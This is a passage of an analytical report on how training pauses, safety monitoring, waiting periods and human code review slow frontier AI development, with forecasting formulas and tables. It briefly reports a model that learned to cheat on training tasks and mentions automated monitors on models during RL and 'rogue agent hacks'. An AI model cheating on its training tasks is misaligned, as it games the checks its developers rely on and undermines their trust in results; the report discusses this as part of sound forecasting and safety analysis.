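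The pauses have so far been short enough that no company has fallen far behind a rival as a result. It is still unknown whether a company facing competition could stop for six months.

### What a pause costs the frontier

A complete standstill of two weeks costs 14 × 14/365, or about half a point on Epoch's index. The real pauses stopped only part of the work at one company, so the estimate needs two more factors:

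cost in points = 14 × (*d*/365) × *s* × *p*

Here *d* is the length of the pause in days, *s* is the share of the company's progress that the pause stopped, and *p* is the share of the company's delay that reaches the frontier. No company has published figures for *s*. One half is a reasonable guess for *p* when two companies are about equally advanced, because either might have produced the next advance.

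| Pause | Days | Cost if the whole frontier stopped | Cost if *s* and *p* are both one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to August | 14 | 0.5 points | 0.13 points |
| OpenAI, September | 11 | 0.4 points | 0.11 points |
| Anthropic, November to January | 42 | 1.6 points | 0.40 points |

OpenAI's hold on its largest run could raise the figure in the first row. If the hold began with the two-week pause in late July, it lasted about five weeks, which would put the upper limit at 1.3 points. OpenAI's smaller runs continued, so the actual effect should be well below that.

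The estimate in the first row may also be too low because OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer. Google was more than five months behind the frontier in May, so it was badly placed to make up for a delay at both leaders. If the two pauses overlapped completely, *p* would be close to 1 and the setback would be about 0.27 points.

If progress has accelerated, each week of delay means more lost progress. At twice the old rate, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic, the upper limit for a six-week delay rises to 3.2 points, though the lag is still six weeks.

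Developers can recover some of the time they lose to a pause. Anthropic's engineers used the April freeze to repair its training tasks and found problems in over 10% of them, including tasks that a model could cheat on and tasks that did not work. Training on broken tasks wastes compute, so part of the freeze was maintenance that Anthropic would have needed anyway. In February, it had thrown away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had learned to cheat.

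### Safeguards that stay after a pause

OpenAI now runs automated monitors on its most capable models during RL and on tests in which the models use tools. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches. Even if the extra cost applied to all of OpenAI's compute, effective compute growth of 15x a year would make up for it in

ln 1.2 / ln 15 = 0.067 years,

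or about 25 days. This is an upper limit for one company, since much of its compute goes to work that needs no such monitoring. The cost is a one-time delay if the share stays at 20%, and it becomes a rate reduction only if each new generation of models needs proportionally more monitoring. Still, the limit is higher than the two weeks that attracted most of the publicity.

Approvals take people's time as well as compute. In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can halt any research job within 35 seconds. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, every job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety justification. If Control Room fails, frontier models stop answering until engineers restore it. OpenAI has not published how long approvals take or how often the system interrupts useful work.

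Further pauses could matter more than any of these safeguards. OpenAI expects to need them as its models improve, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*. Its two pauses took up 25 days, almost a fifth of the roughly 19 weeks between late July and early December. If OpenAI kept pausing at that rate, and *s* and *p* were both one half, the frontier would advance about 5% more slowly. Two pauses are too few to establish a pattern, and no report of a third at OpenAI had appeared by early December.

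### Why the index cannot show the pauses yet

Epoch's interval for Claude Fable 5 implies a standard error of about 2 points. A researcher would need about 125 frontier models from before the pause and 125 from after it to detect a half-point shift at two standard errors, even if the errors in the models' scores were independent. Only 17 models led the index between February 2024 and June 2026.

The comparison is harder because a pause in RL affects models that appear weeks or months later, when other things have also changed. If the underlying pace had doubled at the same time, two weeks of training at the new rate would have made up for a two-week pause.

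Delays to release are much easier to see, and forecasters could mistake them for delays to research. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This pause could keep published scores flat in early 2027 even if Anthropic's unreleased models keep improving. Forecasters should therefore account for such pauses when predicting published scores, but not when predicting frontier capability, which includes unreleased models.

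### The case for a coordinated slowdown

In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,100 people signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

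A company that pauses alone bears all the lost time, and its pause may not make the world safer if a rival soon reaches the same capability. In the earlier example with three companies, delaying all of them held the frontier back three times as long as delaying the leader alone. Coordination turns company-specific friction into shared friction. If every leading developer had Anthropic's six-week delay, the frontier would be up to 1.6 points lower, instead of about 0.4.

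In September Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek an agreement with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic adopted the first step without waiting for others, and OpenAI followed. Thezvi argues that neither company has granted full access, partly because both want to protect their trade secrets. Such limits are a problem for any coordinated pause, because each company needs proof that the others have stopped.

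In his November essay, Amodei goes further and asks Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful new model to help build later ones, with narrow exceptions for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this waiting period.

How much such a rule slows progress depends on how much better the new model is at research. Suppose each company trains two such models a year, and each model makes its research 20% faster than the previous one. During the wait, the company keeps using the old model, so it loses one-sixth of the progress it would otherwise have made in that time.

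| Waiting period | Time lost per model | Time lost per year | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 days | 5 days | 1% |
| 60 days | 10 days | 20 days | 5% |
| 90 days | 15 days | 30 days | 8% |

The wait recurs with every model, so it reduces the rate of progress. If new models made research twice as fast, a 90-day wait would set research back 45 days per model instead of 15.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman answered Amodei's essay within hours with a different plan. They want limits on how far AI may surpass humans. A company could raise these limits only after proving that it had controlled the risks of the next level. UA.News notes that their plan includes no role for government and no penalty for breaking the limits. Such a rule might cause no delay if safety research kept up, or years of delay if it did not.

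### Objections from Washington, Meta and China sceptics

In late September President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors but is not legally binding. By early December Congress had not enacted anything like Amodei's waiting period, though Lotz reports growing calls for restrictions as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift.

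Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that the industry did not need to slow down together, noting that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models on its own because of safety and security concerns. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic partly support him, because they show that companies can stop without a law requiring it. But Meta was behind the frontier, so it had less to lose from a delay than a leading company would have.

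Other critics suspect the leading companies' motives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. If such rules drove out smaller developers, frontier development would depend on fewer companies, and a delay at any one of them would affect it more.

The objection about China is the most important for a forecast, because an American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Thezvi thinks the lead gives the United States more room than Amodei does.

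A joint American pause of six weeks would delay the frontier by the full six weeks, because Chinese models have never been less than four months behind by Epoch's figures. The pause would also cut the average lead from seven months to about five and a half if Chinese developers kept their pace, and by less if they rely on copying American models. Amodei's waiting period would reduce the lead by 20 to 30 days a year, so a seven-month lead would last more than seven years. It would run out much sooner if AI systems did most of the research.

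## Human checking when AI does the research

As AI does more of the research, delays in the remaining human work slow the overall process more. If people do a fifth of the work in a development cycle and AI finishes the rest almost instantly, the cycle takes about as long as the human part. Any approval or review that lengthens the human part then lengthens the cycle by almost the same proportion.

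### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up a program only as far as its remaining one-at-a-time steps allow. Suppose people keep a share *h* of the original working time and AI does the rest *k* times as fast. Then

speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*).

If AI can do 80 hours of a 100-hour project ten times as fast, those 80 hours shrink to 8. People still do the other 20 hours of work, so the project takes 28 hours and is about 3.6 times as fast. If those 20 hours were all spent on checking, and checking takes twice as long because people have to read work they did not write, the project takes 48 hours and is only about 2.1 times as fast.

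| Human hours | Hours AI takes over | Speed-up if AI is 10x as fast | If AI is 100x as fast | If AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 20 | 80 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 40 (checking has doubled) | 80 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The law also implies that the same friction causes a larger proportional delay after automation. A new approval that takes 2 hours lengthens the original project by 2%, but it lengthens the 28-hour version by 7%. Scaled up to a 26-week development cycle, the approval takes about half a week, so a company that runs two cycles a year loses one week a year to it. Once AI has shortened the cycle to about 7 weeks, the company runs seven a year and loses almost four weeks.

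Amdahl's law assumes that every step is necessary and that each waits for the one before. In practice, a reviewer can check one experiment while AI agents run the next, which reduces the delay from checking. The pace can also be limited by compute for experiments rather than by people, in which case some checking adds no delay. But moving staff from writing to checking does not remove the limit. If a team used to spend 80 hours writing for every 20 hours checking, and AI takes over all the writing, the same people can check at most five times as much work.

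### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on AI's share of their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives Claude's share of the company's code. In September, Anthropic added an estimate of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. OpenAI reported the same month that it had built an automated "research intern". People direct this system and give it clearly specified problems, some of which would keep an experienced researcher busy for a few days.

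| Company | What it counted | Result | How it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lines merged into production code that it can attribute to Claude | Over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025 | Its own attribution software |
| Anthropic | AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Ratings by its own models |
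| OpenAI | Successful 4-to-8-hour tasks in which a person stepped in at least once | Over half, over about six months to summer 2026 | An AI classifier that read the sessions |
| OpenAI | Eight-hour days of agent work per day of human work in its research organisation | 3.1 in mid-August 2026 | Its own usage records |

None of these figures can go straight into the formula as the share of work AI has taken over. Writing code is only one part of research, and an agent that runs for eight hours may achieve less than a person in one. All four figures also come from companies that sell the systems they are measuring.

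OpenAI's figure on interventions is the most relevant to delay. If an agent gets stuck while the researcher is asleep, the project loses a night, even if the answer takes five minutes. Researchers can limit the loss by running several agents at once, as a growing number at OpenAI do, but the stuck agent's work still has to wait. OpenAI doesn't report how long its agents waited or how much time the interventions took.

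OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write. Anthropic reports that its employees now come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue, so choosing among them takes more effort than before.

AI has also reduced some institutional friction. OpenAI's researchers used to ask other teams for help with problems in its internal research systems. Its agents are now good at fixing these problems, and a researcher who gets an answer from one in a few minutes doesn't have to wait for another team. Posts in one of the company's main help channels have declined, and one team has stopped holding office hours to help colleagues with their experiments.

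### More code than results

Code output has grown much faster than measures closer to finished research. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, a figure that Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In August, the company reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

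Amdahl's law could explain this gap. If coding became eight times as fast while research as a whole became less than twice as fast, then coding was at most 57% of the original work. The true share could be higher, because eight times as many lines of code may contain much less than eight times as much useful work.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap among software developers, in a study that MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a matching rise in downloads. Making coding 2.8 times as fast would produce a 30% gain in releases if coding were about 36% of the work behind a release and nothing else changed. Human review may account for some of the remaining work, as may design, testing and decisions about what to release. Developers may also have written a lot of code that was not worth releasing.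 The study is therefore good evidence that coding activity overstates output, but only weak evidence that human checking explains the gap.

### Code review at one company

The most detailed evidence on checking comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

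The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably caused only part of this rise. He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and attributed a gain of about 1.5 times to AI. Two stricter methods gave smaller and statistically weaker estimates.

Review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold, partly because the company had more developers. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

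| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests the company merged | 91% | 85% |

By a rough calculation, keeping the old standards of human review would have cut the company's output in April 2026 by between a quarter and almost half, assuming its reviewers could not have done more. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, so people reviewed about 2.4 times as many as before. If the company had kept reviewing 89%, the total could have grown only 2.4-fold. If it had kept the share with a written comment at 39%, the total could have grown only 1.7-fold.

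Human review also took longer when it happened. After the June 2025 order, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the final decision than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. In the 100-hour example, checking that takes 20% longer lowers the speed-up from 3.6 to 3.1. The real effect is probably smaller, because developers can do other work while they wait. AI-written changes may also have been harder in ways the comparison didn't account for.

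He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that the company did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. They found no sign that quality collapsed. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would miss flaws that nobody has found yet, and a company that approves more changes without comment will probably find fewer flaws.

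The company sells software to other businesses and does not train frontier models. A bug in its product usually shows up when a customer complains. A flaw in a training experiment may produce only a slightly wrong number, which researchers then use to decide what to try next. Frontier developers may therefore need more checking than this company did.

### Open-source AI projects

Developers of open-source AI software also review AI-assisted code less often than other code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 public code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few heavy users of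 AI caused most of it.

The review rate fell below 30% for contributors classed as "fleet operators", whose work shows stronger signs of automation. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI cannot account for the whole difference between them and everyone else.

*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review, and closed faster than others. But at the company in He's study, AI-written changes took longer. These results are compatible if AI-written work takes longer to review properly but projects often skip the review. A forecaster therefore needs to know both how long the checks take and whether developers will keep doing them.

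### Research questions without a score

Checking whether research answers its question is harder than checking whether code runs. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents try to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for each question. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

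The agents did all the engineering. They fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven AI experts who answered a survey question beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had started with sensible ideas, tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and given up on the ambitious ones within ten hours. They left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

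These failures suggest that in the summer of 2026, AI's research was still limited by its judgment but no longer by its engineering. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in different agent software, failed in much the same way in a second test on one of the two questions. But two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work. They had also already chosen their own approach to the question.

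To check the work well, Kirgis and colleagues also needed experts on each exact question, and those experts needed days for each review. In a hypothetical case where an agent works for six days and an expert then spends two days judging the result, making the agent ten times faster would shorten the cycle from eight days to 2.6, and the expert's review would take up more than three-quarters of it. Conferences cannot provide this kind of checking because they already struggle with AI-written papers.

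How much this slows frontier development depends on where progress comes from. Anthropic argues that ideas like the transformer arrive years apart and that most progress in between is incremental, the kind of work Claude does well. On this view, weak judgment is a small obstacle. But if a few rare ideas supply most algorithmic progress, as Gundlach and colleagues found for 2012 to 2023, the steps that agents do badly matter much more. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research.

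### Whether AI can do the checking

If AI systems can check each other's work, the human share can shrink towards zero and Amdahl's law sets no lasting limit. This is already true of tasks that a computer can score. Anthropic, for example, regularly asks its models to speed up the training code for a small AI model. A computer times the code and runs fixed correctness tests, so nobody has to judge the result. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold one in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

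A method can score well on an automatic test and still be of little use elsewhere. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers reached a score of 23% in about a week and the agents reached 97%, where 0% is the weak supervisor's own performance and 100% is that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People had chosen the problem and designed the scoring.

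AI reviewers appear useful for ordinary code. Anthropic calculated that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Those bugs had already got past the company's engineers, so the result supports using AI review in addition to human review. It does not show how many bugs an AI reviewer would miss that human reviewers catch, and a company would need to know that before ending human review.

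Evidence on research judgment is more mixed. Anthropic picked 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked its models for a better next step. Another Claude model, which could see how each session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions came out ahead only about 20% of the time. Following a model's suggestion whenever it differed from the researcher's choice would therefore correct some mistakes but also replace some good decisions.

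In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents could consult AI reviewers throughout. The reviewer built into the system never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it mixed fatal objections with minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. Because both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the built-in reviewer has good judgment or would reject any paper.

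Developers may also skip checks that AI cannot yet do well, because faster AI reduces the time it takes to redo a flawed project. Suppose that choosing what to do takes 10 of the 20 human hours in the example and checking takes the other 10, and that a project with a serious flaw has to start again. Before AI, skipping the check shortens each attempt from 100 hours to 90, so it saves time overall only if fewer than 10% of unchecked projects have a serious flaw. With AI, it shortens each attempt from 28 hours to 18, so it saves time if fewer than about 36% do.

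This calculation applies only if somebody notices the failure at the end of the project. Flaws that go unnoticed, such as an error in the data that every later model uses, can do far more damage. Companies also keep some checks for safety, whether or not those checks save time. But competition will push developers to drop checks that exist only to improve the research whenever repeating the work takes fewer resources than checking it. Human review may therefore slow frontier AI development less than one would expect from the number of unchecked results.

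### Whether faster research keeps getting faster

Human checking also affects the feedback loop in which AI helps to build its successors. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue with no growth in the number of researchers or chips. In their model, this happens if

return to research × research gain per index point × 6.5 > 1.

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%, and they estimate it at about 1. The 6.5 is the slope of Epoch's index against the logarithm of compute, which they also apply to algorithms. With these values, each improvement leads to a larger one only if the research gain per index point exceeds 1/6.5, which is the 15% threshold. At the estimated 9%, the product of the three numbers is about 0.6, so each improvement leads to another about 60% as large, and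 the improvements shrink toward zero.

Amdahl's law implies that the research gain per index point falls as AI improves, unless people also hand over more of their work. Making AI's part 10% faster saves about 7% of the total time when that part takes 80 of 100 hours, but less than 3% when it takes 8 of 28. Cunningham and colleagues say the actual gain per point has been rising lately, which suggests that AI has been taking on new kinds of work fast enough to outweigh the limit set by the remaining human steps.

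They also expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of the work until another part holds it back. They reason that AI will help most where results are easy to verify, such as in making models run more efficiently, and less where verification is hard, such as in designing new architectures. If that is right, the loop could produce a burst of progress in the easily checked work and then slow down.

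Their inputs are uncertain, so the 9% could be too high or too low. It assumes a fourfold gain, while a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A true gain of 2 times would halve the 9%, because the estimate depends on the logarithm of the gain. Research effort may also be growing faster than the threefold a year they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If algorithmic progress has not sped up to match, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is above 15%.

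Ramez Naam doubts that the loop is taking off. In September 2026 he read OpenAI's chart of success on real research tasks as flat, while OpenAI described success rates as generally increasing between January and July. OpenAI's later estimate for tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, which counts against Naam's reading. His wider doubt is harder to dismiss, because agents can complete more tasks without speeding up research if people still have to choose the tasks and check the results.

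In August, Anthropic said its research was not yet twice as fast, and in November METR concluded that the company's progress had doubled. Most of the difference between these judgments disappears when causes other than AI are excluded. METR attributed about 80% of the extra speed to Anthropic's use of AI, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times also includes much smaller effects, and the two judgments came three months apart.

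Even a confirmed doubling would not settle whether the acceleration can sustain itself, because a product of 0.6 would also make progress faster for a while before the pace levelled off. A second doubling without a matching increase in staff or compute would be stronger evidence, as would measurements showing that people spend less time on each result while the results remain just as reliable.

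## How to put friction into a forecast

A forecast that extends a capability trend already accounts for most of the friction in AI research, because developers faced that friction while they produced the trend. The forecaster needs to adjust only for changes in friction. The steps below explain how to identify those changes and estimate their effect in months.

1. Choose a capability measure and a milestone, and decide whether unreleased models count.
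2. Write down the period that the baseline trend covers and the frictions that developers faced during it.
3. List only the frictions that have changed since then or will probably change before the milestone, including any that have eased.
4. Classify each change as a one-time delay or a rate reduction, and as company-specific or shared.
5. Estimate its size, in months for a delay and as a percentage of the growth rate for a rate reduction.
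6. Subtract what rivals and workarounds will recover. Chips may keep arriving during a halt, for example, and staff may do other work while they wait.
7. Add up what remains and give a range.

Suppose the trend puts the milestone *T* months away. If new friction lowers the growth rate by a share *r*, and one-time delays add *d* months after recoveries, the forecast becomes

*T* / (1 − *r*) + *d*.

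If friction has eased, *r* is negative.

When the baseline is Epoch's trend of 14 points a year from September 2024 to the summer of 2026, steps 2 to 4 give roughly the following list.

| Friction | In the trend already? | Type | Developers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic incentives, peer review, ordinary company bureaucracy | Yes | No adjustment | |
| Publication embargoes | Mostly | Adjust only if companies become more or less secretive | |
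| Training pauses since July 2026 | Mostly not | One-time delays, or a rate reduction if they keep recurring | One or two at a time |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its training runs | No | One-time delay if its share of compute stays constant | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model internally | No | Rate reduction | Anthropic |
| The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposed to Congress | No, and not yet law | Rate reduction | All American developers |
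| AI agents that solve problems researchers used to take to other teams | Partly | Eases friction | Several |

### Counting the same friction twice

The most common error is to extend the trend and then lower the rate of progress to account for ordinary bureaucracy, which the trend already reflects. Suppose bureaucracy has always made progress 8% slower than it would have been otherwise, and the trend puts a milestone 24 months away. If bureaucracy stays the same, the forecast should be 24 months. A forecaster who lowers the rate by 8% counts the same friction twice and gets 26.1 months.

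When friction does change, the adjustment should cover only the difference. If friction used to remove a share *f*₀ of the possible pace and will now remove *f*₁, the time to the milestone is

*T* × (1 − *f*₀) / (1 − *f*₁).

If the share rises from 10% to 15%, the 24 months become 25.4. Subtracting the whole 15% would give 28.2 months, nearly three months too many.

Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, avoids this error in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). He considers whether flaws in AI systems' reasoning and alignment will delay the automation of coding. He says the trend he extends should already reflect these flaws, because they have limited how much AI helps programmers so far. But he adds that if other abilities improve faster than reasoning and alignment, the flaws will hold back progress more than they used to, and the trend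 may slow.

The exception also applies to human approvals. As AI shortens the rest of the cycle, approvals take up a growing share of it, by Amdahl's law. Forecasters should therefore allow for a friction that stays constant in days if they expect research to speed up, but not if they are only extending the old trend.

A trend fitted only to models released after July 2026 already includes the effects of the recent training pauses, so a forecast based on it needs a further subtraction only if pauses become more frequent.

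### A milestone 24 months away

At 14 points a year, a score 28 points above today's best on Epoch's index is 24 months away. If new approval rules at all the leading companies removed a fifth of algorithmic growth, the frontier would slow by 8%, as in the earlier example, and reaching that score would take 24/0.92, or 26.1 months.

Suppose also that a new law makes every leading developer stop training for two months. No rival can make up for the delay, so the milestone moves to 28.1 months. This result depends on several assumptions, and the table shows the effect of changing them one at a time.

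| Assumptions | Months to the milestone |
|---|---|
| No change in friction | 24.0 |
| Rate 8% lower | 26.1 |
| Rate 8% lower, shared two-month delay | 28.1 |
| Rate 8% lower, but the two-month delay affects only the leader and a rival is one month behind | 27.1 |
| Shared two-month delay, but the approval rules start only after a year | 27.0 |
| Shared two-month delay, but the approvals cost just one month in total because of diminishing returns to research | 27.0 |
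| Friction falls, so the rate is 8% higher, and nobody stops training | 22.2 |
| Underlying pace twice the trend, rate then 8% lower, shared two-month delay | 15.0 |

Friction could fall if companies dropped some of their reviews or published more of their methods, or if AI took over more of the waiting and checking. In the table, such a fall brings the milestone forward by nearly two months. A forecaster who considers only new obstacles will miss this possibility.

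The last row shows why choosing the baseline deserves more effort than estimating friction. If the pace has doubled across frontier labs, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic, the milestone is about a year closer even with both new frictions.

The lower rate would delay a milestone six months away by half a month, while the halt would delay it by two months. If the milestone were five years away, the lower rate would delay it by more than five months.

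### From a single date to a range

One way to get a range is to give each case a probability. For illustration, a forecaster might give a 10% chance to the fall in friction (22.2 months), 30% to no net change (24.0), 35% to a 4% lower rate with a one-month delay (26.0), and 25% to the full 28.1 months. The weighted average is 25.5 months and the median is 26.

The trend is usually more uncertain than the friction estimate. If the trend could be off by six months either way and the friction estimate by two, independent errors of this size combine to √(6² + 2²), or about 6.3 months. Including friction therefore shifts the middle of the forecast more than it widens the range.

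A long shared halt is unlikely but would have a large effect. A 5% chance of a 12-month halt adds only 0.6 months to the average and hardly changes the median, so a forecast is clearer if it reports such a halt separately, with its own probability.

Forecasters have little evidence from which to set these probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers know little about whether energy, chips and investment can keep pace with AI development. It is also unclear how much human oversight automated AI research will need, and whether slow large-scale experiments will limit its acceleration. These gaps justify a wider forecast range than the statistical error in a fitted trend alone would give.

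Forecasts of government action depend on what officials would restrict. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed experts on European policy, who thought governments were rather unlikely to significantly restrict the development of larger models for safety reasons. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict a model's initial public release on safety grounds by 2028, and 50% by 2030. Both groups could be right, because restricting a model's release does not necessarily slow development.

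### Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates AI research within a few years. The project's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project made all its forecasts conditional on progress going "as fast as is technically feasible", for example without government intervention. Until then, it had not decided whether its forecasts adjusted for slowdowns. Its documentation implied that they did, but some of its forecasters were assuming that they didn't.

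The model's dates exclude deliberate slowdowns but include much ordinary friction, because the model relies on trends that real companies produced. To estimate when a milestone will actually arrive, a forecaster should add the expected effect of pauses and new laws, but nothing for everyday bureaucracy.

The group's simplest model shows how much a new friction would change its dates. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, put uplift at 2x in August and assumed that uplift minus one doubles every five months. He expected the Automated Coder at about 20x. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

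5 × log₂(19) = 21 months,

so the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028. A friction that slowed this growth by 8% would add just under two months. If uplift in August was really 1.5x, the date moves back by a full doubling, or five months. METR had measured only 1.04x to 1.2x in a study that it believed was biased downwards, so an error of that size is possible.

Changes in the group's other assumptions have had larger effects. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. The second change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

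The next large revision came after METR reported in November that Anthropic's progress had doubled. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all the forecasters now thought it would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

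Twenty days later, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next pretraining run. People may disagree about whether a six-week delay is substantial, but a forecaster who starts from the group's date should consider adding whatever part of the delay rivals will not make up for.

### General allowances for overruns

Some forecasters add time for problems they cannot specify. Steve Newman, a software engineer, favours a general allowance for overruns because complicated projects tend to take longer than planned. He also argued in *AI 2027 Is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) that the enormous research speed-ups in the AI 2027 scenario are possible only if AI takes over almost every step of the research.

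An allowance for overruns makes sense for a scenario like *AI 2027*, which describes steps nobody has yet carried out. It makes less sense for a forecast that extends a past trend, because the trend already reflects the overruns of real projects throughout the baseline period.

The AI Futures Project's earlier model gave December 2028 for a milestone slightly harder than the Automated Coder, but Eli Lifland, a member of the group, set his own median at 2030 to allow for unknown problems. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate, although he planned to add less time to the group's newer and better-tested model. By November he and his colleagues expected the Superhuman AI Researcher, a more advanced milestone, in 2027. If they are right, both earlier dates were too late, and the extra time made the forecast worse.

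Halstead allows for unknown problems more selectively. He worries that the steps between the Automated Coder and an AI better than top experts at nearly all mental work might include delays that the group's model omits. Until 2026, for example, the model left out the time companies need to retrain their AI with newly discovered methods. In a quarter of his simulations, he therefore makes the stage between these two AIs last at least six months. This minimum affects only the fastest scenarios, where a missing step would matter most.

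### Friction that grows with the pace

Leicht argues in *Homeostatic AI Progress* that fast progress creates its own friction. A company whose product suddenly becomes popular has to hire and manage many people, which can make it less inventive. Customers also use chips that researchers need, and chip suppliers take years to expand. If AI displaces workers suddenly, voters may demand restrictions. Leicht considers the strain inside companies the weakest of these three effects.

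He does not recommend adding a fixed number of months. In his account, friction rises with the speed of progress, which a small model can represent. Let *u* be the pace without friction and *p* the actual pace, measured as a multiple of today's. If friction removes a share *k* × *p* of the possible pace, then

*p* = *u* (1 − *k* × *p*), so *p* = *u* / (1 + *k* × *u*).

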